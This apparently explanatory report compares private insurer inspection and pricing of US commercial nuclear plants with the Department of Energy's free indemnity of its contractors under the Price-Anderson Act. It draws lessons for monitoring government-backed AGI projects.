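# Insurer monitoring and government self-insurance of contractors: commercial nuclear power, the Department of Energy and AGI projects

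## How can insurance make an operator safer, and what changes when the government pays instead?

Insurer monitoring is what an insurance company does to reduce the chance of an accident it would have to pay for. The company inspects the business it insures, charges more where it finds more danger, and attaches conditions to its policies. In the United States, private insurers monitor commercial nuclear power plants in this way. No private insurer does this for nuclear accident liabilities at the laboratories and weapons plants owned by the Department of Energy (DOE), because DOE itself promises to pay those liabilities for the companies and universities that run the sites.

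Writers on AI policy have cited nuclear insurance as a precedent. For a government that wants an AI project done and is willing to bear its risks, DOE's arrangement is a closer precedent than commercial nuclear insurance. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. Here it means an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, about as well as a competent professional, including work it wasn't specially trained for. An AGI operator is the organisation that develops or runs such a system, in this case under a government promise to pay for the harm it does to others.

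### Liability, indemnity and moral hazard

Liability is the legal duty to compensate people one has harmed. An operator can prepare for it by buying insurance for a premium, or by self-insuring, which means bearing the risk out of its own funds. It may also receive an indemnity, a promise by another party to pay its legal liabilities. An insurance policy is in effect an indemnity that the operator pays for, whereas a government indemnity may cost the operator nothing. A government that indemnifies others and buys no insurance to cover that promise is self-insuring, so the cost of an accident comes out of the public budget. DOE does this for its operating contractors, the companies and universities that run government-owned sites.

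Both nuclear arrangements come from the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 to encourage nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) administers one track for the commercial plants it licenses, and the Department of Energy (DOE) administers the other for its own contractors, according to DOE's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023). On the commercial track, each site must carry as much liability insurance as the market offers, currently $500 million. If the damage exceeds that, every large reactor in the country owes a retrospective premium, charged only after an accident, of up to about $158 million, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). On the other track, DOE indemnifies its contractors itself, and since 1988 it has had to include this indemnity in every contract that involves the risk of a nuclear incident. The two tracks were originally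 more alike. The government indemnified both groups for $500 million, and the commercial plants pooled their resources to add $60 million of private insurance, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 109-99*. Congress has extended the Act to the end of 2065, the NRC notes.

People and companies have less reason to prevent losses when someone else will pay for them, a problem economists call moral hazard. Private insurance and government indemnity both create it. On this reasoning alone, one would expect any kind of cover to make accidents more likely.

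In contrast, the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can do some of a safety regulator's work, and sometimes do it better. In a condensed version of the article, published by the Cato Institute, they give two reasons why an insurer would do this. Once the client has paid the premium, the insurer saves money on every loss the client avoids. And an insurer that knows of a cheap precaution can require it, cut the premium by more than the precaution costs, and win customers from its rivals. Ben-Shahar and Logue do not claim that this always works, and they concede that insurers' incentives sometimes diverge from society's.

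### What an insurer can do

An insurer's bluntest tool is refusing cover, which has force where people cannot proceed without a policy. Logue (2015), in *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate*, notes that most Americans cannot buy a house without a mortgage, or get a mortgage without homeowners' insurance. It is also hard to practise law, medicine or engineering without liability cover. A nuclear plant is in a similar position because its licence depends on proof that it can pay claims, although the U.S. Code's title *The Public Health and Welfare*, which contains the Act, also lists self-insurance and private contractual indemnities as acceptable proof, on terms that the NRC sets. Where no law requires cover, an operator that every insurer has refused can carry on without it.

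An insurer that agrees to cover a client can set conditions. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the example of cyber insurers that require clients to use multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has some commercial interest in the subject, though the company did not fund the research.) Conditions are useful when a technology is new because the insurer needs to know only that a practice lowers the chance of a loss, not by how much. Trout imagines insurers asking AI vendors for defences against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system will read. Insurers can also demand more than the law does, as when environmental insurers require clients to follow private codes stricter than public regulations.

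In the standard economic account, moral hazard persists because the insurer cannot see how much care the client takes, and inspection addresses this problem directly. Pollution insurers, for example, send engineers to examine how a landfill operates and where its waste goes, and the engineers tell the owner what to improve. An owner may know which precautions it has taken but not how much each reduces its risk, which an insurer with many clients can estimate. In a recent American study reported by Trout, drivers who let their insurers monitor them in return for a possible discount were safer than average to begin with and became 30 percent safer while monitored. But these drivers had volunteered, so the result is weak evidence of how monitoring affects people who don't want it.

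An insurer can use what its inspector finds to set a risk-based premium, which rises or falls with the assessed danger of the particular operator. Ben-Shahar and Logue compare this premium to a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm an activity imposes on other people. A regulator usually has to require sprinklers of everyone or no one, but an insurer can charge more to owners without them, and owners who can install them cheaply will do so.

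Insurers can set such a price in two ways. For workplace injuries, they can use each employer's past claims, because injuries are common enough to count. Ben-Shahar and Logue cite some direct evidence that this practice has made workplaces safer, especially at larger firms. Disasters such as reactor meltdowns are too rare for this method, so the insurer has to model how an accident would happen and price each operator by the condition of its equipment and the conduct of its staff, which costs more and leaves more room for error. For advanced AI, Trout accepts that prices may for some time follow crude measures such as the size of a company's operations. Such a premium gives a company a reason to do less of a dangerous activity, but hardly any reason to do it more carefully.

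The insurer can also leave part of the loss with the client. With a deductible, the client pays the first part of each loss, and with a copayment, it pays a fixed share. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who are sceptical of regulation by insurance, object that this is just less insurance, and that an insurer deserves no credit for the care people take over losses it declined to cover. Trout partly agrees but replies that even a small deductible can change behaviour disproportionately. That may well be right for health care or car repairs, where the client often has to pay the deductible, but it seems doubtful for an accident that most operators will never have.

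Last, the insurer can contest a claim. If a client lied on its application about something that mattered, the insurer may cancel the policy and refuse to pay. This is cheaper than verifying every application in advance, because the insurer needs to examine closely only the few clients who later report a loss, and the prospect of that examination gives all clients a reason to tell the truth. Insurers can abuse this power, for example by asking vague questions so that they have grounds to refuse claims later. In liability insurance, where the money is meant for victims, refusing a dishonest operator's claim may also leave the people the operator injured with nobody able to pay them.

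### The balance between hazard and correction

Insurance weakens an operator's motive to take care, and the insurer's tools restore some or all of it. Trout's simple model of how these two effects combine begins with an ideal operator that has no insurance, knows the risks, thinks clearly, can pay for any harm it causes, and faces courts that work. Such an operator spends on safety until another dollar of precaution would prevent less than a dollar of harm, and an insurer could not improve on that level of spending.

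Real operators usually take less care than is ideal, and Trout gives several reasons. A firm may be judgment-proof, meaning that it has too few assets to pay for the worst damage it could cause, so others would bear part of the loss. It may expect the government to rescue it or compensate its victims, which economists call charity hazard. Firms that spend on safety research can be at a competitive disadvantage when their rivals also benefit from it. People tend to give too little thought to disasters they have never seen, and Trout thinks this is especially common among the founders of young technology companies.

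Insurance then adds its own moral hazard, which further reduces the operator's care, while the insurer's efforts increase it. If those efforts outweigh the moral hazard, the operator ends up safer than it was without insurance, which Trout calls a net regulatory effect. If they fall short, the result is a net hazard effect. Insurance can therefore make an operator safer only where its incentives were already flawed. Trout finds the most room for improvement in rare catastrophes that injure outsiders, because outsiders cannot put pressure on a firm, while customers worried about their own safety already put some on it.

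Trout acknowledges that an insurer in this model can also reduce its payouts without reducing injuries. Some insurers have done so by helping clients win lawsuits or keep damaging documents hidden. Trout proposes making liability strict, so that an operator pays whether or not it was careless, and clear, so that there is less to dispute in court.

When the government pays instead, the moral hazard remains, but there is no longer an insurer with its own money at stake in correcting it. In principle a government could charge for its promise according to risk, but Trout observes that governments struggle to do this. The Price-Anderson Act is a typical example. For the licensed power reactors that the government agreed to indemnify, the Act sets a fee of $30 a year for each thousand kilowatts of thermal capacity, so a well-run plant owes the same amount as a badly run one of the same size.

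Trout predicts from theory that national compensation funds financed by a fixed levy, such as the American fund for oil spills, would create the worst moral hazard and have no corrective effect. Trout would accept them only alongside stringent regulation. DOE maintains in its 2023 report that its indemnity supports nuclear safety. Public money can also draw private insurers in rather than drive them out, and Trout credits the government's backing under the commercial track of Price-Anderson with doing so.

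### A worked example

An invented example shows how each arrangement affects the operator's incentive to prevent accidents. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would do $1 billion of damage to outsiders, for which the operator would be fully liable. The expected loss, the chance multiplied by the cost, is $100,000 a year. A precaution that costs $30,000 a year would halve the chance of an accident, reducing the expected loss by $50,000 a year. Society gains $20,000 a year if the operator buys it.

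| Operator | What the precaution saves the operator each year | Does it buy? |
|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, able to pay in full | $50,000 | Yes |
| Uninsured, with $200 million in assets | $10,000 | No |
| Fully insured at a flat premium | Nothing | No |
| Fully insured, with inspection and a risk-based premium | Up to $50,000 | Yes |
| Indemnified by the government free of charge | Nothing | Only if ordered to |

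The operator with $200 million is judgment-proof, meaning that nobody can collect more than $200 million from it, however bad the accident. Its own expected loss is therefore $20,000 a year, and halving the chance of an accident saves it $10,000. An operator would need $600 million at stake before the precaution paid for itself. Economists have noted that safety is slightly cheaper for a judgment-proof firm, because if an accident happened, it would lose the money it spent on safety to its victims anyway. Here the discount is the $30,000 cost of the precaution multiplied by the remaining 1 in 20,000 chance of an accident, or $1.50 a year. The firm's wish to survive has a larger effect, because its owners stand to lose future profits as well as present assets. If those profits were worth another $400 million to them, the operator would reach the threshold.

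With a flat premium of, for example, $100,000 a year, the precaution is still worth $50,000, but the insurer keeps the saving. A previously solvent operator that buys such a policy therefore becomes less careful, which is an example of Trout's net hazard effect. A deductible would hardly help. With a $10 million deductible, the operator would gain only $500 a year from the precaution. The deductible would have to be $600 million to make the precaution worth buying.

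If the insurer sends an engineer to confirm that the precaution is in place and lowers the premium from $100,000 to $50,000, the operator will buy the precaution, as it would for any discount above $30,000. The inspection must cost less than $20,000 a year, or it uses up the whole gain, though in practice one visit can check many precautions. The same policy would make the operator with $200 million safer than it was uninsured, but that operator will not buy insurance voluntarily. It would be paying $50,000 for cover and $30,000 for the precaution to remove a risk that costs it $20,000, so the law has to require it to insure.

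A free indemnity has no premium to discount, so the $50,000 saving goes to the government. The government could order the precaution, or even pay for it and still come out $20,000 ahead, but an official has to learn that the precaution exists and insist on it. Congress gave DOE a way to insist in 1988, when the amendments that made the indemnity mandatory also introduced civil penalties for indemnified contractors.

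This calculation leaves out damage to the operator's reputation, loss of the contract, and harm to the operator's own property and staff. For a contractor, these may be the largest considerations. If its owners valued a contract at more than $600 million and were certain to lose it after an accident, they would buy the precaution unprompted, whether or not the contractor was indemnified.

### Five questions to ask of any monitor

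A private insurer, a government inspectorate or the agency that pays for the work could take on the job of finding the precaution and insisting on it. Five questions help compare them.

1. Does the monitor lose money in an accident? Ben-Shahar and Logue rest their case for insurers mainly on better information and on competition, but they add that having to pay for its mistakes gives an insurer a reason to get its information right. An insurer that misjudges a risk loses profit and may go out of business, while an agency that misjudges it does not have to pay for the harm out of its own earnings.

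2. Is it independent of the operator, and of the agency that wants the work done? A captive, an insurer owned by the single firm it insures, fails on the first count, and Trout would bar large AI companies from using one to meet an insurance requirement. A mutual, owned by all the firms it insures, is a better prospect than it sounds, since each member helps to pay for the others' accidents. A government department that commissions the work, pays for it and also inspects it has a conflict of its own: a finding that stops the work stops the department's own programme.

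3. Can it get in? A monitor needs entry to the site, the records and the staff, and it needs this before an accident. Where the work is secret, that includes security clearances.

4. Can it impose a cost? An insurer can raise the premium or withdraw cover, and a regulator can fine the operator or shut it down. An adviser whose reports the operator is free to ignore can do neither, however good the reports are.

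5. Does it understand the technology? The insurer that covers American nuclear plants keeps nuclear engineers on its permanent staff. In AI, by Trout's account, virtually all the relevant expertise sits inside the companies that a monitor would have to inspect, and a government agency would struggle with this as much as an insurer would.

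## How do insurers inspect and price US commercial nuclear plants?

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) writes the liability insurance for every commercial nuclear power plant in the United States. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) insures the plants themselves against damage. ANI's policies pay for harm to people and property outside the plant, and DOE promises to pay for the same kind of harm when one of its contractors causes it. ANI is therefore the closer private counterpart of the DOE indemnity, but NEIL also matters because it gives power companies another reason to check on one another.

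### The liability pool

ANI is a pool of insurance companies. It issues the policies, collects the premiums and handles the claims, while each member company takes an agreed share of the premiums and any losses. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report to Congress written for the NRC by staff at the consulting firm ICF, describes in detail how the pool works. ANI supplied much of the material on insurance, so the report's favourable judgements of the arrangement are partly ANI's own.

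Insurers formed the pool in 1956, the year before Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. The pool issued its first policy in June 1957, covering a company that transported nuclear material, and its first reactor policy in September 1958. It could offer $60 million of cover, four times the most insurers had ever made available to any other American industry.

ANI insured 58 operating power plant sites at the start of 2019, and the US has had one serious accident at a commercial nuclear plant, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. With so little data, ANI's underwriters (the staff who decide whom to insure and at what price) rely mainly on judgement. They treat the whole industry as one risk spread over decades, so that premiums from years with few losses cover the losses in bad years.

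The pool shrank from 58 members in 1998, 47 of them in the liability programme, to 23 in 2019. Some left after the attacks of September 11, 2001, because ANI's policies cover terrorism, and one left after the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011. The share of each liability policy that members kept rose from 31 percent in 1998 to 66 percent in 2019, and they passed the rest to reinsurers, which insure other insurers. The largest reinsurer in 2019 was NEIL, with 27 percent. The power companies own NEIL, so that share of the "private" liability cover was the industry's own money.

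Insurers also offered less coverage in real terms in 2019 than in 1957, even though US plants had only one serious accident in those six decades. Arceneaux and colleagues calculate that the 1957 limit of $60 million was worth about $546 million in 2019 dollars, while the actual limit in 2019 was $450 million.

ANI's standard policy covers the plant's owner and anyone else who may have contributed to the accident, except the federal government. If a supplier's faulty valve caused a release of radiation, ANI would pay on the supplier's behalf. Lawyers call this economic channelling, because one policy covers the liability no matter who was to blame. The insurer does not have to add up its exposure under hundreds of suppliers' policies, and it can learn most of what it needs to know by inspecting the plant. But suppliers have less reason to worry about being sued. After a severe accident, the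 insurers and the insured also waive most of their usual legal defences, so victims need to prove only that the plant's radioactive material harmed them. This comes close to the strict and clear liability that Trout wanted, because it leaves the insurer less room to save money in court.

### Who inspects, and with what powers

The engineering department of American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) employs engineers, people with a background in nuclear operations, and health physicists, who specialise in protecting people from radiation. According to ANI's *Engineering*, they inspect reactors, fuel facilities and plants that are closing down, and they review operating events and planned modifications. The health physicists examine how plants protect their workers from radiation and control releases into the environment. The department also evaluates potential reactor sites and new reactor designs that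 do not yet have an operating record.

American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety* describes two main products of this work. Underwriters get information they use to decide on cover and price, and the plant gets recommendations for making a loss less likely or less severe. Trout (2024) notes in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that ANI gives the plants' owners its inspection reports as well as its recommendations, drawing on research by John Gudgel, who studies insurance as private regulation.

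Trout argues that ANI's monopoly makes it a better adviser. An insurer with competitors may hesitate to pay for safety research that those competitors can copy, or to press advice on a client who can leave. ANI has no competitors for this cover, and its clients must insure. The argument is reasonable, but it conflicts with Ben-Shahar and Logue's case for insurers as regulators, which relied partly on insurers competing for customers. ANI lacks that motive, though it still has a motive to avoid claims.

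The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) prints a model of the liability policy that the NRC accepts as proof of cover. The policy's second condition lets the insurers inspect the plant at any time, and examine the owner's books and records as far as these relate to the insurance. If the insurers' representative finds a condition he believes is "unduly dangerous", he may ask the owner to correct it without delay. If the owner does not, the insurers may suspend the cover by notifying the owner and the NRC. The suspension starts at midnight on the NRC's next business day after it receives the notice, and lasts until the insurers confirm in writing that the owner has corrected the problem.

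Suspending a plant's insurance is a much stronger power than raising its premium. A suspension would put the reactor's licence in question, and the regulator would learn within about a day that a specialist considered the plant dangerous. The public would also lose access to the insurers' money just when an accident seemed more likely. An insurer would presumably hesitate to suspend coverage except in an emergency, and the power is probably useful mainly as a threat.

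ANI's present inspection clause may differ in detail from the one printed in the regulations, because the printed form is old and the NRC accepts variations on its text. The form still refers to the Atomic Energy Commission, which the NRC replaced in the 1970s, and it gives victims two years after a policy ends to bring a claim, whereas ANI's current policies give them ten.

### How findings change the premium

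ANI bases its price first on the reactor's type, use, size, location, containment (the structure meant to hold in radioactive material) and operating history. Size and location usually matter most. Owners pay more for larger reactors and for reactors near many people and expensive property. Pricing by size and location does not reward careful operation, since an owner cannot move a plant or easily shrink it.

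The operating history factor reflects the operator's conduct. Underwriters consider the plant's radioactive releases, regulatory record and abnormal occurrences. They compare each reactor with all the others they insure, then apply a credit to the better performers and a charge to the worse ones. This makes the premium risk-based, as defined in the previous section, although less of it depends on the operator's care than on the plant's size and geography.

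In 2019 the average premium for the full $450 million of cover was $987,000 at a site with one reactor, $1.5 million with two and $1.9 million with three. Each extra reactor adds less to the premium than the first because all the reactors at a site share the same policy limit. By 2025 the average for a single-reactor site was about $1.1 million, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, and the policy limit had risen to $500 million.

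Much of the premium money eventually goes back to the owners. About 75 percent of each premium goes into a reserve that ANI may use only for claims and the cost of handling them. The other 25 percent covers engineering, administration, taxes, brokers' commissions and the insurers' profit. The insurers also keep the investment income on the reserve. After ten years ANI returns part of the reserve money, and how much depends on the claims of the whole industry. Owners got back about 92 percent of the reserve premiums they paid in 2008, but only about 21 percent of those they paid in 1989, after a decade of heavier claims.

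Every owner gets back the same percentage, whether its plant had a perfect record or caused the claims. The refund also reduces the penalty for poor performance. For example, if ANI added 20 percent (an invented figure) to the premium of a badly run single-reactor site, the owner would pay an extra $220,000 a year. If 70 percent were refunded, as with 2008 premiums, the owner would get back $154,000 after ten years, without interest. At an interest rate of 5 percent, that refund is worth about $95,000 when the owner pays the charge, so the effective penalty is about $125,000 a year.

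A penalty of that size would easily justify the $30,000 precaution in the previous section's example, but not a repair costing several million dollars a year. Even a doubled premium would cost a single-reactor site only another $1.1 million before refunds. The price can therefore push owners towards cheap improvements in procedure or maintenance, but decisions about expensive equipment must depend on other things, such as the regulator's orders and the owner's fear of losing the plant.

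The premium is also a poor guide to the odds of a disaster. The average site paid about $1.5 million in 2025 for $500 million of cover. If this were a fair price for only the chance of an accident that used up the whole policy, each site would have such an accident about once in 333 years, and the 58 sites that ANI insured in 2019 would together have one roughly every six years. No accident has used up a policy since the first reactor policy in 1958. Three Mile Island came closest, costing the pool about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the $140 million available at the time. Most of the premium must therefore reflect other things, including refundable reserves, running costs, small claims and the insurers' discomfort with a risk they cannot calculate.

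### The layers of cover

The ANI policy is only the first layer of the money available after an accident. The figures below are from the NRC, as of July 2025.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount | Does inspection affect the price? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | ANI's members and reinsurers | $500 million per site | Yes |
| Second | Owners of all 95 participating reactors | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total | No |
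| Surcharge if the first two may not suffice | The same owners | Up to about $7.9 million more per reactor, or $750 million in total | No |
| Beyond these | Congress decides whether to provide more | No fixed amount | No |

The total is a little over $16 billion, and the first layer is about 3 percent of it. In 1957 private insurers supplied $60 million out of $560 million, or about 11 percent, and the government promised the rest. Today the industry provides nearly all of the money above the first layer, through retrospective premiums. The reactor count includes one unit at San Onofre in California that no longer operates but remains in the scheme. As other plants close and leave the scheme, the second layer will shrink unless new reactors join or inflation adjustments make up the difference.

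ANI also administers the second layer but does not price it by risk. In 2019 it charged the same $30,000 a year for each reactor, to cover administration and the chance that some owners would fail to pay after an accident. ANI would advance up to $30 million to cover such defaults after one accident and could recover the money later.

After an accident, ANI would work out each owner's share by a formula in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix I*, which divides the damage above the first layer among reactors in proportion to their maximum premiums. Large reactors all have the same maximum, so each pays an equal share. If an accident did $3 billion of damage, ANI's insurers would pay the first $500 million and the owners of the 95 reactors would divide the remaining $2.5 billion, at about $26 million per reactor, including the damaged one. A company with ten reactors would owe about $263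 million even if the accident happened at someone else's plant.

On its own, the second layer gives an operator little more reason to be careful about its own plant than a flat-rate policy would. The operator pays about one cent of every dollar of damage above $500 million, and premiums on the other 94 reactors cover the other 99. The law also spreads the payment out. In 2020 an owner could owe at most about $20.5 million per reactor per year for each accident, so a full retrospective premium, then about $138 million, would have taken nearly seven years to collect.

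However, each owner has a reason to care how the others behave. An owner with ten reactors could owe almost $1.6 billion for an accident that it had no part in, and nothing it does at its own plants reduces that exposure. It can reduce it only by pressing the others to be careful or by paying somebody to inspect them. All the owners benefit from this whoever pays, so each would prefer that the others paid. One solution is a joint inspectorate that every owner must fund.

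The layers also limit ANI's own stake. Preventing an accident saves the insurers up to $500 million, but reducing an accident's damage from $10 billion to $5 billion saves them nothing, because they pay their maximum either way. ANI does help plants and public authorities prepare for emergencies, and it takes containment into account when setting premiums, so its engineers do not ignore severity. But nobody in the private insurance market has a direct financial reason to look for precautions that would make a very large accident somewhat smaller. The owners as a group do, until the damage exhausts the second layer.

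### The utilities' mutual and the industry's inspectors

NEIL insures owners against the cost of stabilising and decontaminating a reactor after an accident. The NRC requires them to hold at least $1.06 billion of this insurance at each reactor site. It added the rule after Three Mile Island because it feared that owners might be unable to pay for the cleanup. ANI stopped insuring plants directly against property damage in the late 1990s, and NEIL is now the only insurer that provides the required cover. According to Data Center Post, a trade publication, mutuals such as NEIL also pay for damage to the plant and for losses during long outages, and insurers of nuclear property rely on engineering assessments.

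NEIL probably has more reason than ANI to worry about ordinary failures. An accident can wreck a reactor without releasing much radiation, and NEIL would then have to pay an enormous amount and ANI little. Three Mile Island was roughly this kind of accident. Claims from outside the plant came to only $71 million, while the reactor needed a long and costly cleanup. Because NEIL is a mutual, its members also share the cost of any one member's carelessness.

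NEIL secures much of the monitoring by requiring its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an inspection body that the industry created after Three Mile Island. INPO inspects plants, and collects and circulates best practices, so NEIL does not need to duplicate its work. Because owners are legally obliged to hold insurance, NEIL can use its control over that insurance to make sure they all join INPO. Trout, again drawing on Gudgel's research, sees the requirement as an example of insurers and an industry regulating themselves together, and has suggested a similar mutual for AI developers.

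INPO cannot suspend insurance or levy fines, so its influence depends on the people who read its reports. In one case that Trout takes from Joseph Rees's 1996 book on INPO, a utility ignored INPO's warnings. INPO took the unusual step of showing them to the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. That was a harsher penalty for the executives than any premium ANI charges, but it worked only because INPO could take its warnings to the board and to a regulator with real powers.

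The researchers Trout cites attribute this self-regulation's success to peer pressure, the industry's shared dependence on fragile public trust, and the constant possibility that the government would step in. The retrospective premiums fit with the first two, since they make one company's accident expensive for all of them. But owners joined the second layer in 1977, two years before the Three Mile Island accident, and founded INPO only after it. The prospect of paying for one another's accidents was evidently not enough by itself to make them set up an inspectorate. The accident and the threat of tougher regulation that followed were probably the larger cause.

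### What do the insurers add to the regulator?

The NRC inspects the same plants and has far greater powers. It can order changes, seek financial penalties and revoke a licence.

| Body | What it would pay after an accident | Its main power over a plant |
|---|---|---|
| ANI | Up to $500 million for harm outside the plant | Adjusting the premium and suspending cover |
| NEIL | The costs of damage and cleanup at the plant | Setting the terms of insurance that the NRC requires |
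| INPO | Nothing itself, though its members would owe retrospective premiums | Warnings to fellow owners, to boards and to the NRC |
| NRC | Nothing from its own earnings | Orders, penalties and the licence |

ANI says its inspections are independent and supplement those of the NRC and INPO. It also says it stays in touch with both organisations to minimise redundant work. This saves money and spares the plants some visits, but it makes ANI less useful as a check on the regulator, because ANI will not find problems the NRC missed if it skips what the NRC has already examined.

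The most direct evidence for an effect on safety comes from *Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial nuclear power* (Gudgel, 2023), which compares liability and property premiums with key measures of nuclear safety and reports a relationship between them. If plants with worse safety records pay more, insurers can tell good operators from bad ones and charge them accordingly, which sceptics of regulation by insurance often doubt.

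But a correlation of this kind cannot show that insurers make plants safer, especially since ANI says that the operating history it uses in setting premiums includes the plant's regulatory performance and abnormal occurrences. If underwriters raise the premium when the NRC finds fault with a plant, premiums will track the NRC's findings even if ANI's engineers never notice anything themselves. A better test would be whether ANI's ratings predict problems that the NRC has not yet found, or whether plants improve faster after a premium increase than similar plants without one.

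By 2018 ANI had returned about 62 percent of the reserve premiums it collected from 1957 to 2008. The rest, about $475 million by subtraction, went on claims and legal costs or stayed in reserve for them. This is about 28 percent of everything that policyholders paid in those years. For most kinds of insurance, Trout treats a ratio of claims to premiums below 40 percent as a sign that the price may be too high, but this test works poorly here because an insurer against rare disasters should look very profitable until one happens. The pool's half-century of low claims is often cited in its favour and is what one would expect if the plants were very safe, but luck could also have produced it if they were moderately dangerous.

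Even if the plants are very safe, it is hard to tell how much of that is due to insurers. All the plants have the same liability insurer and the same regulator, and NEIL requires their owners to belong to INPO, so there is no uninsured group to compare them with. Comparing safety over time does not help much either, because INPO and the on-site insurance requirement both appeared in the years after Three Mile Island. An improvement since then could be due to either of them or to the NRC's own changes. No study yet appears to have separated the insurers' contribution from the rest.

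The response to Fukushima suggests that the regulator did more than the insurer to drive safety improvements. The NRC set up a task force and then ordered plants to obtain extra pumps and generators, to monitor the water in their spent fuel pools more closely and, at reactors similar in design to Fukushima's, to improve their emergency vents. ANI followed events closely and sent its members regular updates, but did not change its premiums or reserves. Keeping premiums the same may have been right, if the NRC's orders reduced the risk by as much as the accident had revealed. Either way, the price of insurance gave owners no reason to install the new equipment.

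The insurers probably add more where claims are common. Most nuclear liability claims arise without a major accident. They come from workers who were exposed to radiation, or from neighbours who blame an illness or a fall in property values on a plant's routine releases, sometimes decades later. These lawsuits multiplied after 1979. They give ANI a continuing financial reason to have its health physicists check worker protection and releases. The NRC doesn't have that financial reason because it pays none of the claims.

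This work could reduce harm, but some of it may only reduce payouts. Good radiation records help a plant show that a worker's exposure was low, which benefits the insurer even if exposure never falls. Trout warned of insurers who cut costs by winning lawsuits instead of preventing injuries, and ANI's stated legal positions reflect the same interest. It opposes punitive damages and supports requiring people to show a physical injury before they can claim for distress. It also worries that a 2015 court decision, *Cook v. Rockwell*, may let property owners sue under state law for damage too slight to count under the Price-Anderson Act. ANI argues that such limits keep money available for people with serious injuries, which may be right. But the limits would not make plants safer, and they fit poorly with Trout's expectation that nuclear-style insurers would press for stricter rules.

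The insurers provide a second group of specialists who can enter a plant at any time, whose employers lose money if it has an accident, and who do not answer to the NRC, which licenses it. These specialists plausibly catch some problems that the NRC would miss, but how many, and how serious, is unknown. DOE-owned sites, which no private liability insurer inspects, are the closest thing to a comparison group, but they also do different work and are regulated differently.

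## Why does the Department of Energy insure its contractors itself?

The law requires the Department of Energy (DOE) to indemnify its contractors, and DOE recommended keeping the indemnity in its 1983, 1999 and 2023 reports to Congress. It believes that capable contractors would refuse nuclear work without the indemnity, and that private insurance for its sites would be poor value even if it were available. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), the pool that covers the commercial plants, has routinely declined to insure DOE contractors. DOE sites therefore lack insurer inspections partly because insurers chose not to cover them.

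### What the indemnity covers

Government indemnities for nuclear work date back to the Manhattan Project. At that time, contractors negotiated their own terms, subcontractors had no automatic cover, and the government could pay only if Congress had appropriated the money, according to the Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group's *Response to U.S. Department of Energy Notice of Inquiry* (2021). The group represents eleven DOE contractors, including Bechtel, Fluor and Honeywell, so it has a stake in the subject. Congress included contractors in the 1957 Act to close these gaps in cover, but let the government choose which ones to indemnify.

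Before 1988 DOE offered the indemnity only where it judged that an accident could do at least $60 million of damage. Officials had to call a project dangerous in order to protect the public from it, which was politically awkward. In the early 1980s New Mexico wanted a guarantee for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground store for radioactive waste, but DOE would say only that it had a "current intention" to indemnify the plant's operator. The 1988 amendments ended DOE's discretion over whether to offer the indemnity.

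The contractor pays no premium, and DOE covers losses from the first dollar. Like ANI's policy, the indemnity covers anyone who turns out to be liable. When Congress debated the Act in 1957, the Senate gave the example of a badly maintained aircraft crashing into a reactor, in which case the indemnity would cover the airline too. It excludes workers' compensation claims, acts of war, and damage to on-site property used in the activity where the accident occurred. DOE interprets all three exclusions narrowly and treats sabotage and terrorism as covered.

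A federal agency normally may not promise money that Congress has not yet appropriated. The Act waives this rule for the indemnity, so DOE can commit itself to billions of dollars. Congress set the limit at $10 billion in 2005, with an inflation adjustment at least every five years, and it reached about $13.7 billion in 2018. The Department of Energy's *Adjustment of Indemnification Amount for Inflation* (2023) raised it again. Consumer prices had risen by about a fifth since 2018, which would put the new limit at roughly $16.5 billion. Courts cannot award more than the limit for one accident. If a court finds that the damage is likely to exceed it, the President must send Congress a compensation plan within 90 days.

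When Congress extended the Act in 2024, it raised the limit for accidents abroad from $500 million to $2 billion, according to Morgan Lewis' *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024). It also removed the requirement that the nuclear material involved belong to the United States. DOE had asked for both changes the year before.

### Cover for gross negligence and wilful misconduct

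The indemnity applies even if the contractor caused the accident through gross negligence (extreme carelessness) or wilful misconduct. In *Price-Anderson Act Reauthorization* (2002), Guttman, a lawyer who has represented nuclear weapons workers, noted that courts had left commercial plant owners open to some punitive damages, and that procurement rules limited the indemnity of defence contractors who committed wilful misconduct. He found no evident limit for DOE contractors.

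The contrast with defence contractors may be smaller than it appears. Under the standard defence clause, a contractor whose senior officials act in bad faith loses cover for the government's claims against it and for damage to its own property. The clause, as DOE quotes it in a footnote to its 2023 report, does not withdraw cover for claims by injured outsiders.

Before the 1988 renewal, members of Congress proposed to stop indemnifying contractors for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. DOE had told a House committee in 1986 that those terms were legally imprecise, and that the uncertainty might drive contractors away. Insurers wrote in 1987 that the chance of a private insurance market covering only this risk was "very remote indeed". Congress kept the full indemnity and gave DOE the power to fine contractors instead. The House considered another accountability proposal before the 2005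 renewal, but Congress did not adopt that one either.

Opponents also argued that excluding misconduct from coverage would leave victims unpaid. That is a good argument against an exclusion but not against subrogation, in which the government pays the victims in full and then recovers the money from the contractor. The objections to subrogation are that contractors might leave and that courts would spend years deciding whether a contractor had been negligent or grossly negligent. Contractors say they would have to treat an indemnity with an exception for gross negligence as no indemnity at all, because they would be accused of it after any large accident.

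### Would contractors leave?

The Department of Energy (DOE) argued for the indemnity in its *Report to Congress on the Price-Anderson Act*, finished in 1999, and made much the same case in 2023. Universities and other nonprofits run several of its laboratories, and some told DOE they would have to stop running them without the indemnity. For many suppliers, DOE's work is a small part of their business and not worth a risk that could bankrupt them.

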